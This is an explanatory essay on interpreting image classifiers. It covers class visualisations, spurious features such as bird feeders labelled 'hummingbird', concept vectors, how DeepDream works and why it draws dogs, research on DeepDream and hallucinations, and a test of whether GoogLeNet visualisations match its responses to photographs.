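For the picture with logits of 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "banana", the derivatives of the "dog" probability with respect to those logits are 0.132, −0.096 and −0.035. Apart from rounding, the negative derivatives always cancel the positive one exactly, because the probabilities sum to one. So a search that maximises this probability puts as much weight on lowering the other logits as on raising the one for "dog". If the search maximises the "dog" logit instead, the derivatives are 1, 0 and 0.

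Simonyan and colleagues also tried raising the probability, and the results were "not visually prominent". They took this as confirmation of their explanation, but it also fits the suggestion in *Feature Visualization* that softmax makes the search harder. With 1,000 equal logits, for example, the derivative for the chosen class is only about 0.001, so the first steps would be tiny. Taking the logarithm of the probability solves this particular problem:

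$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative for the chosen class is now $1 - p_c$, or 0.999, but half of the weight still goes to lowering the other logits. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert informally observed that this version seemed no better than using the raw probability, which slightly favours Simonyan's explanation.

Maximising the "dumbbell" logit can also produce a different picture from maximising the probability of "dumbbell". ImageNet has separate classes for dumbbells and barbells. Suppose that an arm raises both logits by 2. Maximising the "dumbbell" logit would then add an arm to the picture. But if "barbell" is the only other likely class, the arm hardly changes the probability of "dumbbell", so a search that maximises the probability would gain little by adding one. An arm in a picture made from logits therefore needn't help the network tell a dumbbell from a barbell.

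### What the arm can mean

Even if an arm does raise the score, a class picture doesn't show how much the network depends on it. Suppose that a dumbbell and an arm each add a fixed amount to the "dumbbell" logit, and that the best rival label always has a logit of 4:

| Role of the arm | Dumbbell adds | Arm adds | Label for a dumbbell alone | Label for an arm alone | Label for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
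| Helpful | 6 | 3 | dumbbell | rival | dumbbell |
| Sufficient | 6 | 5 | dumbbell | dumbbell | dumbbell |
| Necessary | 3 | 3 | rival | rival | dumbbell |

In all three cases, a picture with both a dumbbell and an arm scores highest, so the class picture would show both. The class picture shows what raises the score, but we can't tell from it what the network needs.

Looking through the training pictures would test Mordvintsev's guess about why the arm appeared, but finding out whether the network uses arms to recognise dumbbells requires changing its input. The simplest test is to give it pictures of arms without dumbbells. Pictures of dumbbells alone would test whether the arm is necessary.

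### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports the most thorough search for things that often accompany an object and are enough on their own to produce its label. A spurious feature is something that often accompanies an object without being part of it, and that a classifier uses as evidence for the object's label. Neuhaus and colleagues call it harmful if it can produce the label when the object is absent.

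They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small misleading changes to its input, because an ordinary network's pictures would have been mostly noise. The logit of a class is a constant plus the contributions of 2,048 activations in the last layer before the logits. For each class, the researchers applied principal component analysis to these contributions. This method finds the combinations that vary most across the class's training pictures, and it lets one write the logit for picture $x$ as

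$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

where $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ is the contribution of combination $l$ to class $k$. For "hummingbird", one of these combinations turned out to represent bird feeders.

To see what a combination represents, they started from a plain grey picture and changed it in 200 steps to raise $\alpha_l^{(k)}$. They did this for the 128 combinations that varied most in each class, and kept the ten whose pictures had the highest confidence for the class. A researcher looked at each picture alongside the five training photographs with the highest contributions and heatmaps of the regions responsible. If all of these mainly showed something other than the object, the feature counted as spurious. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

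Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained only the companion. Four ImageNet classifiers, three of them without the special training, all labelled photographs of feeders as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus plants as "koala". So the problem probably comes mostly from the training pictures rather than from any one network.

The networks had to choose from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which don't include bird feeders, and that can explain part of this. But some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still labelled those images "hummingbird", even though "bee" is one of the classes.

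Only about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. A network can evidently learn to treat an accompanying object as evidence for a class even if most of the training pictures don't contain it, so the network that drew dumbbells with arms needn't have seen an arm with every dumbbell.

The researchers selected these photographs partly because the classifiers mislabelled them, so they can't show how often such mistakes happen. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) avoids this problem in a small supplementary test, which used ten photographs of the companion for each of three classes, chosen without using a network. The specially trained ResNet-50 labelled six of the ten feeders "hummingbird", eight of the ten scenes of canals and buildings "gondola", and seven of the ten US flags "flagpole". Removing the positive contributions of the spurious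 combinations from the logits reduced these numbers to three, four and zero. This is good evidence that the combinations were causing many of the mistakes, although the test used only 30 photographs.

### Do larger training sets help?

Neuhaus and colleagues also made a dataset called Spurious ImageNet. For each of 100 classes, it has 75 photographs that show a companion object without the class object. Dumbbell is one of these classes, so a classifier can give that label to something other than a dumbbell, but this doesn't prove that the companion is an arm.

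They scored classifiers by how well the probability of a class separates real examples of it from photographs of its companion. The score is the chance that a random real example gets the higher probability, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares networks trained only on the usual 1,000 classes with networks that first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection with many more classes:

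| Network | 1,000 classes only | Larger collection, then 1,000 classes | Larger collection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

The larger collection probably helps because it has separate labels for some of the companions, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. Part of the gain disappears when the network then trains on the 1,000 classes again. CLIP-type models adapted to ImageNet scored up to 0.919, about the same as the middle column.

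Some classes scored much worse than these averages. The specially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.630 overall but only 0.279 for "flagpole", so it usually gave a flag without a pole a higher "flagpole" probability than a real flagpole. The comparison between networks is also slightly unfair, because every photograph had to mislead at least two of four classifiers. One of the four was a smaller ConvNeXt, which may have lowered the scores of similar networks.

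Newer models also rely on things that often appear alongside an object. Many of ImageNet's "carton" pictures have a watermark in Chinese characters. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) added a transparent watermark to ordinary test images and found that models from ResNet-50 to large foundation models, trained on very broad data, used it as evidence for "carton". *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious correlations that mislead models combining vision and language, and attributed 33.1% of them to objects that often appear together. In one example, a model answered that a person walking with ski poles was skiing.

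### Removing the companion

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, did something closer to a test of what a network needs. They took the five most important last-layer features for each of 232 classes and asked five people whether each feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, such as fingers for "band aid". (A later search of all 1,000 classes with this approach found 630, more than Neuhaus and colleagues did, but its criteria were weaker.)

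Singla and Feizi then added noise either to the region of a spurious feature or to part of the object itself, and measured how much accuracy fell. For "drake", a male duck, noise on any of the spurious regions reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the duck's own features reduced it by less than 5%. Across all the classes, four standard networks showed no significant difference between the two kinds of noise. This suggests that networks often depend on the surroundings, but the test is imperfect because the regions came from heatmaps, which don't follow the edges of objects exactly, and because adding noise makes a picture unlike the training data.

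Photographs that naturally lack the companion avoid those problems. *Don’t Judge an Object by Its Context* gives the example of a classifier that learned to recognise skateboards from pictures that usually included a person. It relied on the person and could fail to recognise a skateboard when nobody was in the picture. In the terms of the table above, the person was necessary for at least some pictures.

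Small objects seem especially likely to cause this. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) identified 15 ImageNet classes with very strong spurious features, and found that their objects were smaller and less central than those in a set of easier classes. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that some objects fill only one of the patches that a transformer divides a picture into. The network then often uses the rest of the scene to choose a label.

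Adding a companion object can be informative too, but a change of label doesn't prove that the network learned the two things together. *Activation Atlases* added noodles to a photograph of a frying pan to make GoogLeNet more likely to label it "wok", and suggested that the training set had more woks with noodles. Adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", probably because one feature responded both to a baseball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Patches of this kind changed the label to the intended one in only about two out of five training images.

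### Class pictures without access to the network

Simonyan's method needs gradients from inside the network. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a search through written descriptions. An image generator draws a description, the classifier gives the probability of the target class, and language models use the result to revise the description. The search stops once the classifier has assigned ten pictures in a row to the target class, or after 1,000 rounds, which would take about four hours per class on the researchers' hardware.

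ResNet-50 often labelled pictures of water, waves or sea animals "snorkel" although they didn't clearly show a snorkel. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) had already found that classifiers could confidently label underwater scenes "snorkel" and toasted bread "toaster". A vision transformer labelled scenes of someone typing "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

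The method can also miss things, as it did for "howler monkey", perhaps because the relevant evidence was the texture of dense leaves, which is hard to put into words. The image generator might also add things that often accompany an object, such as water around a snorkel, which makes it harder to tell what the classifier contributed. The classifier's response to a finished picture without a snorkel is still informative, though.

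### Boats with more or less water

There was also a numerical test of the dumbbell picture itself. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured whether a concept such as "arm" raises the score of a class. They collected pictures of the concept, 30 in some experiments, along with random pictures, and trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer. The direction that best separates them is the concept's vector, $v$. For a picture $x$ from class $k$, the sensitivity to the concept is

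$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of activations and $h_k$ is the function that turns them into the class's logit. If $S$ is positive, moving the activations slightly in the direction of the concept raises the logit. The final score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive $S$, and repeated runs with different random pictures check that it isn't an accident. Of the concepts that Kim and colleagues compared, "arm" mattered most to "dumbbell", as the 2015 pictures had suggested.

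However, the result depends on whether the vector represents arms. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) compared ways of training such vectors on a ResNet-50. One was Kim's method, which needs only labels for whether each photograph contains the concept. Another used outlines of the objects and trained the vector to respond only inside them. Water often helps to show that a photograph contains a boat, but it doesn't help to locate the boat.

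Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then used activation maximisation to picture the vectors. With outlines, the boats had less water around them, the cars had fewer roads and the horses had less grass or hay. The network was the same in each case, so the extra water came from how the researchers had trained the vector. Comparing a few pictures by eye is fairly weak evidence, but they also ran a numerical test. For each concept, they collected photographs that the first vector had wrongly accepted, and trained a second vector with these as the positive examples. Averaged over 148 concepts, the second vector still detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing.

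ImageNet's labels also describe whole photographs, so the weights behind a class's logit can reflect its surroundings. Similarly, if some of the pictures used to train the "arm" vector showed people lifting weights, the vector may partly represent gyms or even dumbbells. That would raise the "dumbbell" score even if arms themselves did not. Photographs of bare arms, chosen without using the network, would be a more direct test.

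## DeepDream: birds in leaves and dogs in noise

To make a class picture, a researcher has to choose a label. In their June 2015 post, Mordvintsev and colleagues also described a version in which the researcher chooses only a starting picture and a layer, and the method strengthens whatever the layer already responds to in the picture. Their example is a cloud that looks slightly like a bird. The first pass makes it look a bit more like one, so the layer responds more strongly on the next pass, and eventually a detailed bird appears. They called the technique Inceptionism, after the design of the network, and named the code DeepDream, which is what most people now call the technique.

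The MIT Press Reader dates the idea to the night of 18 May 2015. Mordvintsev worked on a Google team in Zurich that kept spam and pornography out of search results, and neural networks were his side project. Researchers at Oxford had reconstructed photographs from the activations in a network's middle layers, and he decided to strengthen the activations instead. He first tried this on an image of a cat, cropped from a photograph of a cat and a beagle. In the resulting image, the cat had two pairs of eyes on its head, another pair on its haunches and dog-like features all over its body, and a couple of spiders had appeared in the background.

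The researchers released their code on 1 July, in *DeepDream - a code example for visualizing Neural Networks*. Three weeks later, Mike Tyka's recap, *Deepdream/Inceptionism* (2015), listed seven websites that would process anyone's photographs.

### The algorithm

The code is in a notebook called *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, which uses a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. It raises the sum of the squares of all the activations in a layer, over every channel and position:

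$$L(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = 2 \sum_i a_i(x) \, \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}$$

(The notebook describes the objective as the L2 norm, which is the square root of this sum and has a gradient in the same direction.) The second formula weights each unit's gradient by its current activation, so the layer's response to the picture determines what the method amplifies. Other things being equal, a unit at 0.6 affects the picture three times as much as a unit at 0.2, and a unit at 0 has no effect.

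The notebook's example is a photograph of a cloudy sky, 1,024 pixels wide and 575 high. With the default settings, which use layer mixed4c, it works like this:

1. Make copies of the photograph at four sizes, called octaves, each 1.4 times as large as the one before. The smallest is about 373 by 210 pixels.
2. Take the smallest copy and shift it by a random amount, up to 32 pixels in each direction.
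3. Run it through the network as far as the chosen layer, and move the pixels along the gradient of $L$. Scale the step so that the average colour value changes by 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 255.
4. Undo the shift. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten gradient steps.
5. Subtract the original copy to isolate the detail that the steps added. Enlarge this detail, add it to the next larger copy and go back to step 2, until the full-size copy is done.

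The random shifts (jitter) suppress fine noise, as they do in feature visualisation. The octaves let DeepDream draw features at several sizes, because a channel's feature covers a roughly fixed number of pixels. An eye that is 50 pixels wide in the smallest copy ends up about 137 pixels wide in the finished picture, and the later octaves can add smaller eyes around it. *Feature Visualization II*, a set of online experiments separate from the 2017 article of a similar name, found that the added details become smaller relative to the picture as its resolution increases.

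The notebook can also feed the finished picture back in. It enlarges the picture by about 5%, crops it to the old size, runs the whole procedure again and repeats this 100 times. According to the notebook's comments, the original picture becomes irrelevant after a while, and one can start from random noise instead. Each round keeps the central 95% of the width, and $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006, so the last frame covers what used to be the central six pixels of the sky, and almost everything in it must come from the network. Some patterns come up more often than others, which is "suggestive of basins of attraction", according to the notebook.

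### Three independent features

A small example shows why squaring the activations matters. Suppose a layer has three features, for wings, fur and wheels, and a photograph of leaves activates them at 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Suppose also that a pixel change that raises one feature doesn't affect the others, and that their gradients are the same size.

With the squared objective, the gradient for a feature at $a$ is $2a$. A step of size 0.1 turns $a$ into $1.2a$, and ten steps multiply it by $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2. With a plain sum of the activations, the gradient is 1 for every feature, so each step adds 0.1 whatever the photograph shows:

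| Feature | At the start | After ten steps, sum of squares | After ten steps, plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 0.6 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Fur | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wheels | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

With the sum of squares, patterns that were faintly present grow, but absent ones do not appear, and wings remain three times as strong as fur. With the plain sum, wings end up only a third stronger than fur, and wheels appear even though they were absent at the start, so the finished picture depends much less on the photograph.

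The plain-sum column assumes that the wheel feature can respond to small changes. If ReLU has switched off all its units, its gradient is 0 and the feature stays at 0 under either objective, at least until other changes to the picture switch some of its units on.

### Overlapping features

Real features aren't independent, because they use the same pixels and are built from the same simpler features in earlier layers. Suppose the layer also has a feature for dog faces, and any pixel change that raises fur or dog faces by 1 raises the other by 0.5. A photograph activates fur at 0.6 and dog faces at 0. The first step of the squared objective raises fur to 0.72, which raises dog faces to 0.06. From then on, dog faces have their own gradient. After ten steps, fur is at 4.9 and dog faces, which started at 0, are at 3.4.

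This is probably how Mordvintsev's cat acquired dog-like features. Cats and dogs both have fur, eyes and muzzles, so strengthening the response to a cat also strengthens features that GoogLeNet learned for dogs.

Groups of similar features also have an advantage, because increasing one increases the others. If five features each overlap with the other four by 0.5 and start at 0.05, each grows by a factor of 1.6 per step and reaches 5.5 after ten steps. An independent feature that starts at 0.6, twelve times as high, reaches only 3.7.

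Features can also work against each other. *Feature Visualization II* gives the example of two features with exactly opposite gradients on a picture of four pixels:

$$g_0 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad g_1 = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose two features have opposite gradients, so that $g_1 = -g_0$. If the objective is a plain sum of their activations, the gradients cancel and the picture doesn't change. The squared objective weights each gradient by its feature's activation. If the activations are 0.6 and 0.2, the total is $2(0.6 g_0 + 0.2 g_1) = 0.8 g_0$, so the stronger feature grows and the weaker one shrinks. No picture can maximise every feature in a layer at once, which helps to explain why DeepDream produces recognisable animals instead of a blur of everything the network has learned.

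### What one pass detects and what the loop adds

A detailed bird in the finished picture is therefore weak evidence that the network detected a bird in the leaves, because the first pass needs to produce only a faint response to something that shares features with birds.

The notebook also scales the steps, which makes the evidence weaker still. Each step changes the colour values by an average of 1.5, however little the layer responds. If the three features had started at 0.006, 0.002 and 0, the unscaled gradient would have been a hundred times smaller, but the scaled step would have been the same. A nearly empty sky changes as much as a photograph full of animals, so the amount of new detail doesn't show how much the network detected.

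Mahendran and Vedaldi, of the Oxford group whose work Mordvintsev had built on, provide some evidence about what a single pass contains. In *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), they recorded the activations a photograph produced in one layer, then searched from random noise for a picture that produced the same ones. For AlexNet, they got within 10% to 20% of the original activations even in the deepest layers. The reconstructions of a red fox grew blurrier with depth, but they kept the details of that particular fox in every layer before the fully connected ones (the last few, where each unit draws on the whole picture).

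So the activations from a single pass represent the actual photograph fairly faithfully, not a scene full of extra animals, and the loop must be responsible for most of what DeepDream adds. The experiment didn't include GoogLeNet, but it would be surprising if its middle layers were very different in this respect.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also made a version of DeepDream that stays closer to the first pass, which they called caricaturization. It raises

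$$\sum_i a_i(x) \, \max\{0, a_i(x_0)\}$$

where $x_0$ is the original photograph. The weights on the features now come from the first pass and never change. In the example with independent features, ten steps of size 0.1 would bring wings from 0.6 to 1.2 and fur from 0.2 to 0.4, instead of to 3.7 and 1.2, because the growing responses no longer feed back into the weights.

Even this version put several extra fox heads in the background when it used a fully connected layer. Such a layer keeps little information about position, so a second head anywhere in the image can raise the same activations as the first. The extra heads therefore needn't mean that the network had detected foxes in the background. Reconstructions of other photographs from a fully connected layer also contained several copies of the animal or its parts, at different positions and sizes.

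### Strokes, fox heads and whole objects

Mordvintsev and colleagues reported that lower layers tend to produce strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers produce complex features or even whole objects. This is because strengthening edges can only add more edges or make them stronger, while increasing the activation of a unit in a higher layer means assembling the whole arrangement of simpler features that it responds to.

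Mahendran and Vedaldi's caricatures are a fairly clean test of this, because only the layer changed. Every caricature used the same photograph, again the red fox, and the same network, VGG-M, which is similar to AlexNet. The first block of layers just made the colours more saturated. The second convolutional layer brought out long lines, the fourth brought out round shapes and the fifth the fox's head. The fully connected layers gave mixtures of fox heads.

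The artist Gene Kogan's *Deepdream prototypes* (2015) looks like an exception, because an early part of GoogLeNet brought out chalice-shaped bowls. But Kogan also made animations by zooming repeatedly and switching between layers, and a loop like that can build up a shape larger than any single feature in the layer.

*Feature Visualization II* varied both the layer and the starting picture. It started from class pictures made partly with GoogLeNet, such as "stoplight" and "volcano", and the objective was the plain sum. Some layers added much the same things to every picture. Layer mixed4a always added animal eyes and fur, mixed4b tended to add animal faces, and mixed5a added little beyond general textures. The starting picture mattered more in mixed4c, where the stoplight picture gained sharper bridges, doors and trees, while the volcano picture gained animal faces and clouds.

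These results are informal and could differ for photographs and the squared objective. The starting picture should matter less with a plain sum, which makes its effect in mixed4c more interesting.

Another experiment in the same set started from a natural image and raised the score for the label "junco", a small bird. This added only noise unless the procedure also blurred the picture. Raising the activations of a whole middle layer gave clear shapes without any blurring. So a natural starting picture isn't enough to explain why DeepDream's results are recognisable. *Feature Visualization II* suggests that middle-layer activations change more smoothly than the final scores as the picture changes, but it doesn't explain why.

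### Leaves, horizons and rocks

In the examples that Mordvintsev and colleagues published, birds and insects appeared in leaves, towers and pagodas appeared on horizons, and buildings appeared in rocks and trees. They attributed this to the features already in a photograph, which bias the result, as one would expect from the squared objective.

"Inceptionism: Going Deeper into Neural Networks" doesn't say which features were responsible, but some guesses are possible. A leaf has a curved outline and fine, regular veins, a bit like a wing. Photographs of birds and insects also often include leaves, so some features may respond to both, as with the bird feeders that classifiers labelled "hummingbird". A horizon has the sky and ground line that usually surround a tower. Rocks have straight edges and corners, which are evidence for walls. Nobody seems to have checked these guesses by measuring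 which channels responded to the original photographs.

Another problem with comparing the photographs is that the June post doesn't say which network processed the horizon, the rocks and the leaves. The researchers used at least two networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on MIT's Places dataset, which shows kinds of places rather than objects. The notebook says that the Places network made many of the pictures in the original post, and the July post shows a rocky landscape that this network had processed. If the Places network drew the towers and buildings and the ImageNet network drew the birds, the difference may come from the training data as much as from the photographs. Running both networks on all three photographs would settle this.

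### Buildings in noise and dogs everywhere

Pictures made from random noise show the effect of the training data more clearly, because the starting image can't explain what appears in them. The June post has six of these pictures, which its caption attributes to the Places network. They show architecture and none of the dogs DeepDream is known for. The researchers' gallery marks pictures from this network as "Places205-GoogLeNet", which indicates that it had the same design as the ImageNet network. The buildings must therefore come from what it learned from the Places data.

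The dogs come from networks trained on ImageNet. According to *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, more dogs appeared as people made more pictures from the higher layers. The zooming loop eventually replaces the starting picture, so with such a network it should produce much the same animals from noise as from a photograph of the sky. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* also shows pictures from networks trained on places and on cars, and these pictures contain other structures instead of dogs. The comparisons are by eye, but the differences are easy to see.

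About 12% of ImageNet's classes are dogs, and *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* attributes the dogs in DeepDream images to how often the network saw dogs in training. Hawranke and Scherffig, in *Hallucinating canines*, add that five of the ten classes with the most images are dogs, and that the Yorkshire terrier has the most. The ranking can't matter much, because the largest class has less than 2% more training images than the average.

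Frequency alone doesn't explain the dogs well, because 88% of the classes aren't dogs. People appear in many ImageNet photographs but rarely in DeepDream pictures, and only three of the classes are for people. This suggests that the labels matter more than how often something appears in the photographs. Separating 118 breeds takes many detailed features, and Hawranke and Scherffig point to a channel in mixed4c, the notebook's default layer, that responds to dogs. Many of these features must overlap, and the example with five overlapping features shows how such a group can outgrow a single feature that starts out much stronger. Training a second network on the same photographs, with one label for all dogs, would test this directly. If the explanation is right, the second network should draw fewer dogs.

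DeepDream often produces dogs, yet dogs were also among the classes for which AlexNet was hardest to fool. Both results arise because many of the classes are similar dog breeds. A fooling image needs a high softmax probability for one breed, and similar breeds compete for that probability. DeepDream stops at a middle layer, where there is no softmax, so features that many breeds share can all grow together.

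One can also change what appears without changing the training data. The notebook has a version that uses a second picture as a guide. At each position $p$ of the layer, it finds the position $q$ in the guide whose activations match best, and uses the guide's activations there as the gradient:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q \; A_p \cdot G_q, \qquad \text{gradient at } p = G_{q^*}$$

Here $A_p$ is the list of activations at position $p$ and $G_q$ is the guide's list at position $q$. With a photograph of flowers as the guide, the sky fills with patterns that the flowers also activate in the layer, though these are still limited to features the network has learned.

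### DeepDream in hallucination research

Many people noticed that DeepDream's pictures resemble the hallucinations caused by LSD, mescaline or psilocybin, as Scientific American's *Teaching Machines to See* reported. Psychologists have since used the pictures to study how strange visual experiences affect people without the other effects of a drug.

Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2017) filmed a university campus with a panoramic camera for *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*. They applied DeepDream to every frame, using a fairly high layer of GoogLeNet, and tracked movement between frames so that the patterns stayed attached to things in the scene. Viewers wore a virtual reality headset and could look around freely.

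Twelve people watched the processed video and the original, and answered 17 questions about each experience. For each question, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the answers would be if the two experiences differed than if they didn't. Ten questions had a Bayes factor above 3, the researchers' threshold for evidence of a difference, including those about patterns, strangeness, vividness and the sense of space.

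They also compared the answers with those of 15 people who had received psilocybin in an earlier study, and concluded that the experiences were broadly similar. This part is much weaker. The two groups were different people in different experiments, and there was evidence that the experiences differed in intensity. For the other 13 comparable questions, the Bayes factors gave no clear evidence for or against a difference. A study this small could easily miss real differences.

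In a second experiment, 22 people tried to hold down a mouse button for one, two or four seconds while they watched. Psychedelic drugs often distort the sense of time, but the processed video had no detectable effect on how long people held the button. The Bayes factor was 0.194, which means the results were about five times more likely if the video had no effect than if it had one. The distorted sense of time may therefore depend on other effects of the drugs, not on the visual changes alone.

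The 2017 article says that DeepDream changes the picture to reduce categorisation errors, but this doesn't match the settings it reports, which specify a middle layer. *Increased Entropic Brain Dynamics during DeepDream-Induced Altered Perceptual Phenomenology* (Greco, Gallitto and colleagues, 2021) used the same algorithm and says that it maximises the layer's activation, so the labels play no direct part.

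Greco and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 20 people with electrodes on the scalp while they watched a two-minute film clip and then its DeepDream version. During the DeepDream version, the signal over the front of the head was less predictable (it had higher entropy) and there were more connections between regions at high frequencies. Studies of psychedelic drugs have reported similar changes, but nobody in this experiment took a drug, and another common measure of entropy showed no difference. Everyone also saw the original clip first, so the order could explain some of the effect. The researchers chose this order because the DeepDream clip had seemed to be a strong experience in a pilot, and they worried that seeing it first would affect responses to the original.

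*Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility* varied the order of the videos across 52 participants. The DeepDream videos still raised their ratings on a questionnaire about altered experience, so at least this effect doesn't depend on which video comes first.

These viewers were correctly seeing a strange video, whereas a hallucination in the ordinary sense arises without such a picture in front of the eyes. Some hallucinations also look completely real, which DeepDream's patterns rarely do. Suzuki (2026), in *Beyond the reducing valve*, accepts both limits of the comparison, and notes that people with Parkinson's disease or dementia with Lewy bodies can see people and animals that they can't distinguish from real ones.

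In *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks*, Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman (2024) therefore added an image generator to the classifier. Activation maximisation then gives realistic pictures, which they compared to hallucinations in neurodegenerative disease, while the results without the generator look more like psychedelic patterns. They report that the pictures matched patients' ratings well. A match in appearance does not show whether the brain produces hallucinations in a similar way, but they say their predictions for experiments could hold even if the analogy with the brain fails.

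*Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics in terms of replay-dependent plasticity* proposes a different mechanism, in which the network's activity changes while its input stays the same. The researchers trained networks on handwritten digits with an algorithm that alternates between a waking phase, driven by pictures, and a dream-like phase, in which the network generates its own activity. They then gradually shifted the networks from the first phase towards the second. At first, extra strokes appeared on the digit. At the strongest setting, the original digit was gone, but the result still had smooth strokes and the rough form of a digit. As with DeepDream, the training data determined what appeared. But this is closer to a hallucination than a DeepDream video is, because the picture itself does not change.

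## Testing whether visualisations show how GoogLeNet reads photographs

The pictures of fur, dumbbells and dogs all came from searches for strong responses. They help to explain how a network handles ordinary photographs only if photographs produce those responses in much the same way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked this for GoogLeNet and found large differences through most of the network. (Robert Geirhos also led the 2018 experiments on texture and shape.)

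### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested visualisations of units in the last layer, where each unit computes the logit for one class, because it's hard to be sure what a hidden channel responds to. If a visualisation for "cat" shows what GoogLeNet uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do, such as units that respond to paws.

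They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualisations for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. In every layer, they then measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pairs:

1. two photographs of the same class
2. two photographs of different classes
3. a photograph and a visualisation of the same class

They left out photographs that GoogLeNet mislabelled, and compared only a sample of the pairs. (Comparing all the photographs of different classes would have taken about 1,800 years.)

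Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks a layer's activations from lowest to highest for each picture and gives 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. To make layers comparable, they rescaled the result:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{same}}$, $r_{\text{diff}}$ and $r_{\text{vis}}$ are the average correlations for the three kinds of pairs, in the order of the list. A visualisation scores 1 if it resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than unrelated photographs do. For example, correlations of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32 give a score of 0.1.

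In roughly the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, the score was close to 0, meaning that a visualisation of a cat was about as different from photographs of cats as photographs of pizza or aeroplanes were. The score rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

Low scores in the earliest layers aren't a serious problem, since a picture can have unusual edges and colours and still show the right object. The middle layers matter more because many of their units respond to textures, patterns and parts of objects.

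The higher similarity scores in layers near the end of the network are only weak evidence for the visualisations. The search had raised the logit for the class, and GoogLeNet had labelled all the photographs correctly, so some similarity there was almost inevitable. Similar activations in late layers can also arise from quite different activations in earlier ones. For example, a unit that adds two earlier activations outputs 8 whether they are 4 and 4 or 8 and 0.

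### What the low scores can mean

A reviewer raised the possibility that visualisations score badly just because they don't look like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then recalculated $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of the same classes on which standard networks are less accurate, and from NINCO, the hand-checked set of things outside ImageNet's classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The researchers concluded that unfamiliarity can't explain the low scores unless visualisations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

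NINCO's subjects are unfamiliar to GoogLeNet, but the images are still photographs, with natural lighting and textures. Drawings of cats would be a more informative control. If drawings also scored near 0 in the first two thirds of the network, a low score wouldn't mean that a picture misrepresents what GoogLeNet has learned about cats.

The layout of the pictures could also lower the score. GoogLeNet's largest layer has 802,816 activations, from 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions, and the correlation compares them position by position. An ear in the top left of one picture and an ear in the middle of another therefore count as different, even if the same channel responds to both. Photographs often have their subject near the middle, while visualisations tend to repeat a pattern all over the picture. Later layers have far fewer positions, which may partly explain why the score rises there.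 Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the pictures would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

The score is also noisy in layers where the two kinds of photograph pairs are almost equally similar. If $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ are only 0.02 apart, an error of 0.01 in $r_{\text{vis}}$ changes the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues excluded the few layers with a gap below 0.01 and smoothed the scores for the rest, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the score for any one layer.

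A high score wouldn't prove that a visualisation is right either. If every cow in the training set stood on grass and a unit responded only to the grass, a realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass the check and still give the wrong idea of what the unit detects. The dumbbells with arms raise the same problem.

So the check is good evidence that these visualisations activate most of GoogLeNet differently than photographs do, but weaker evidence that they show the wrong features. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is too broad for a test of one network's last layer, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

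### Two units with the same visualisation

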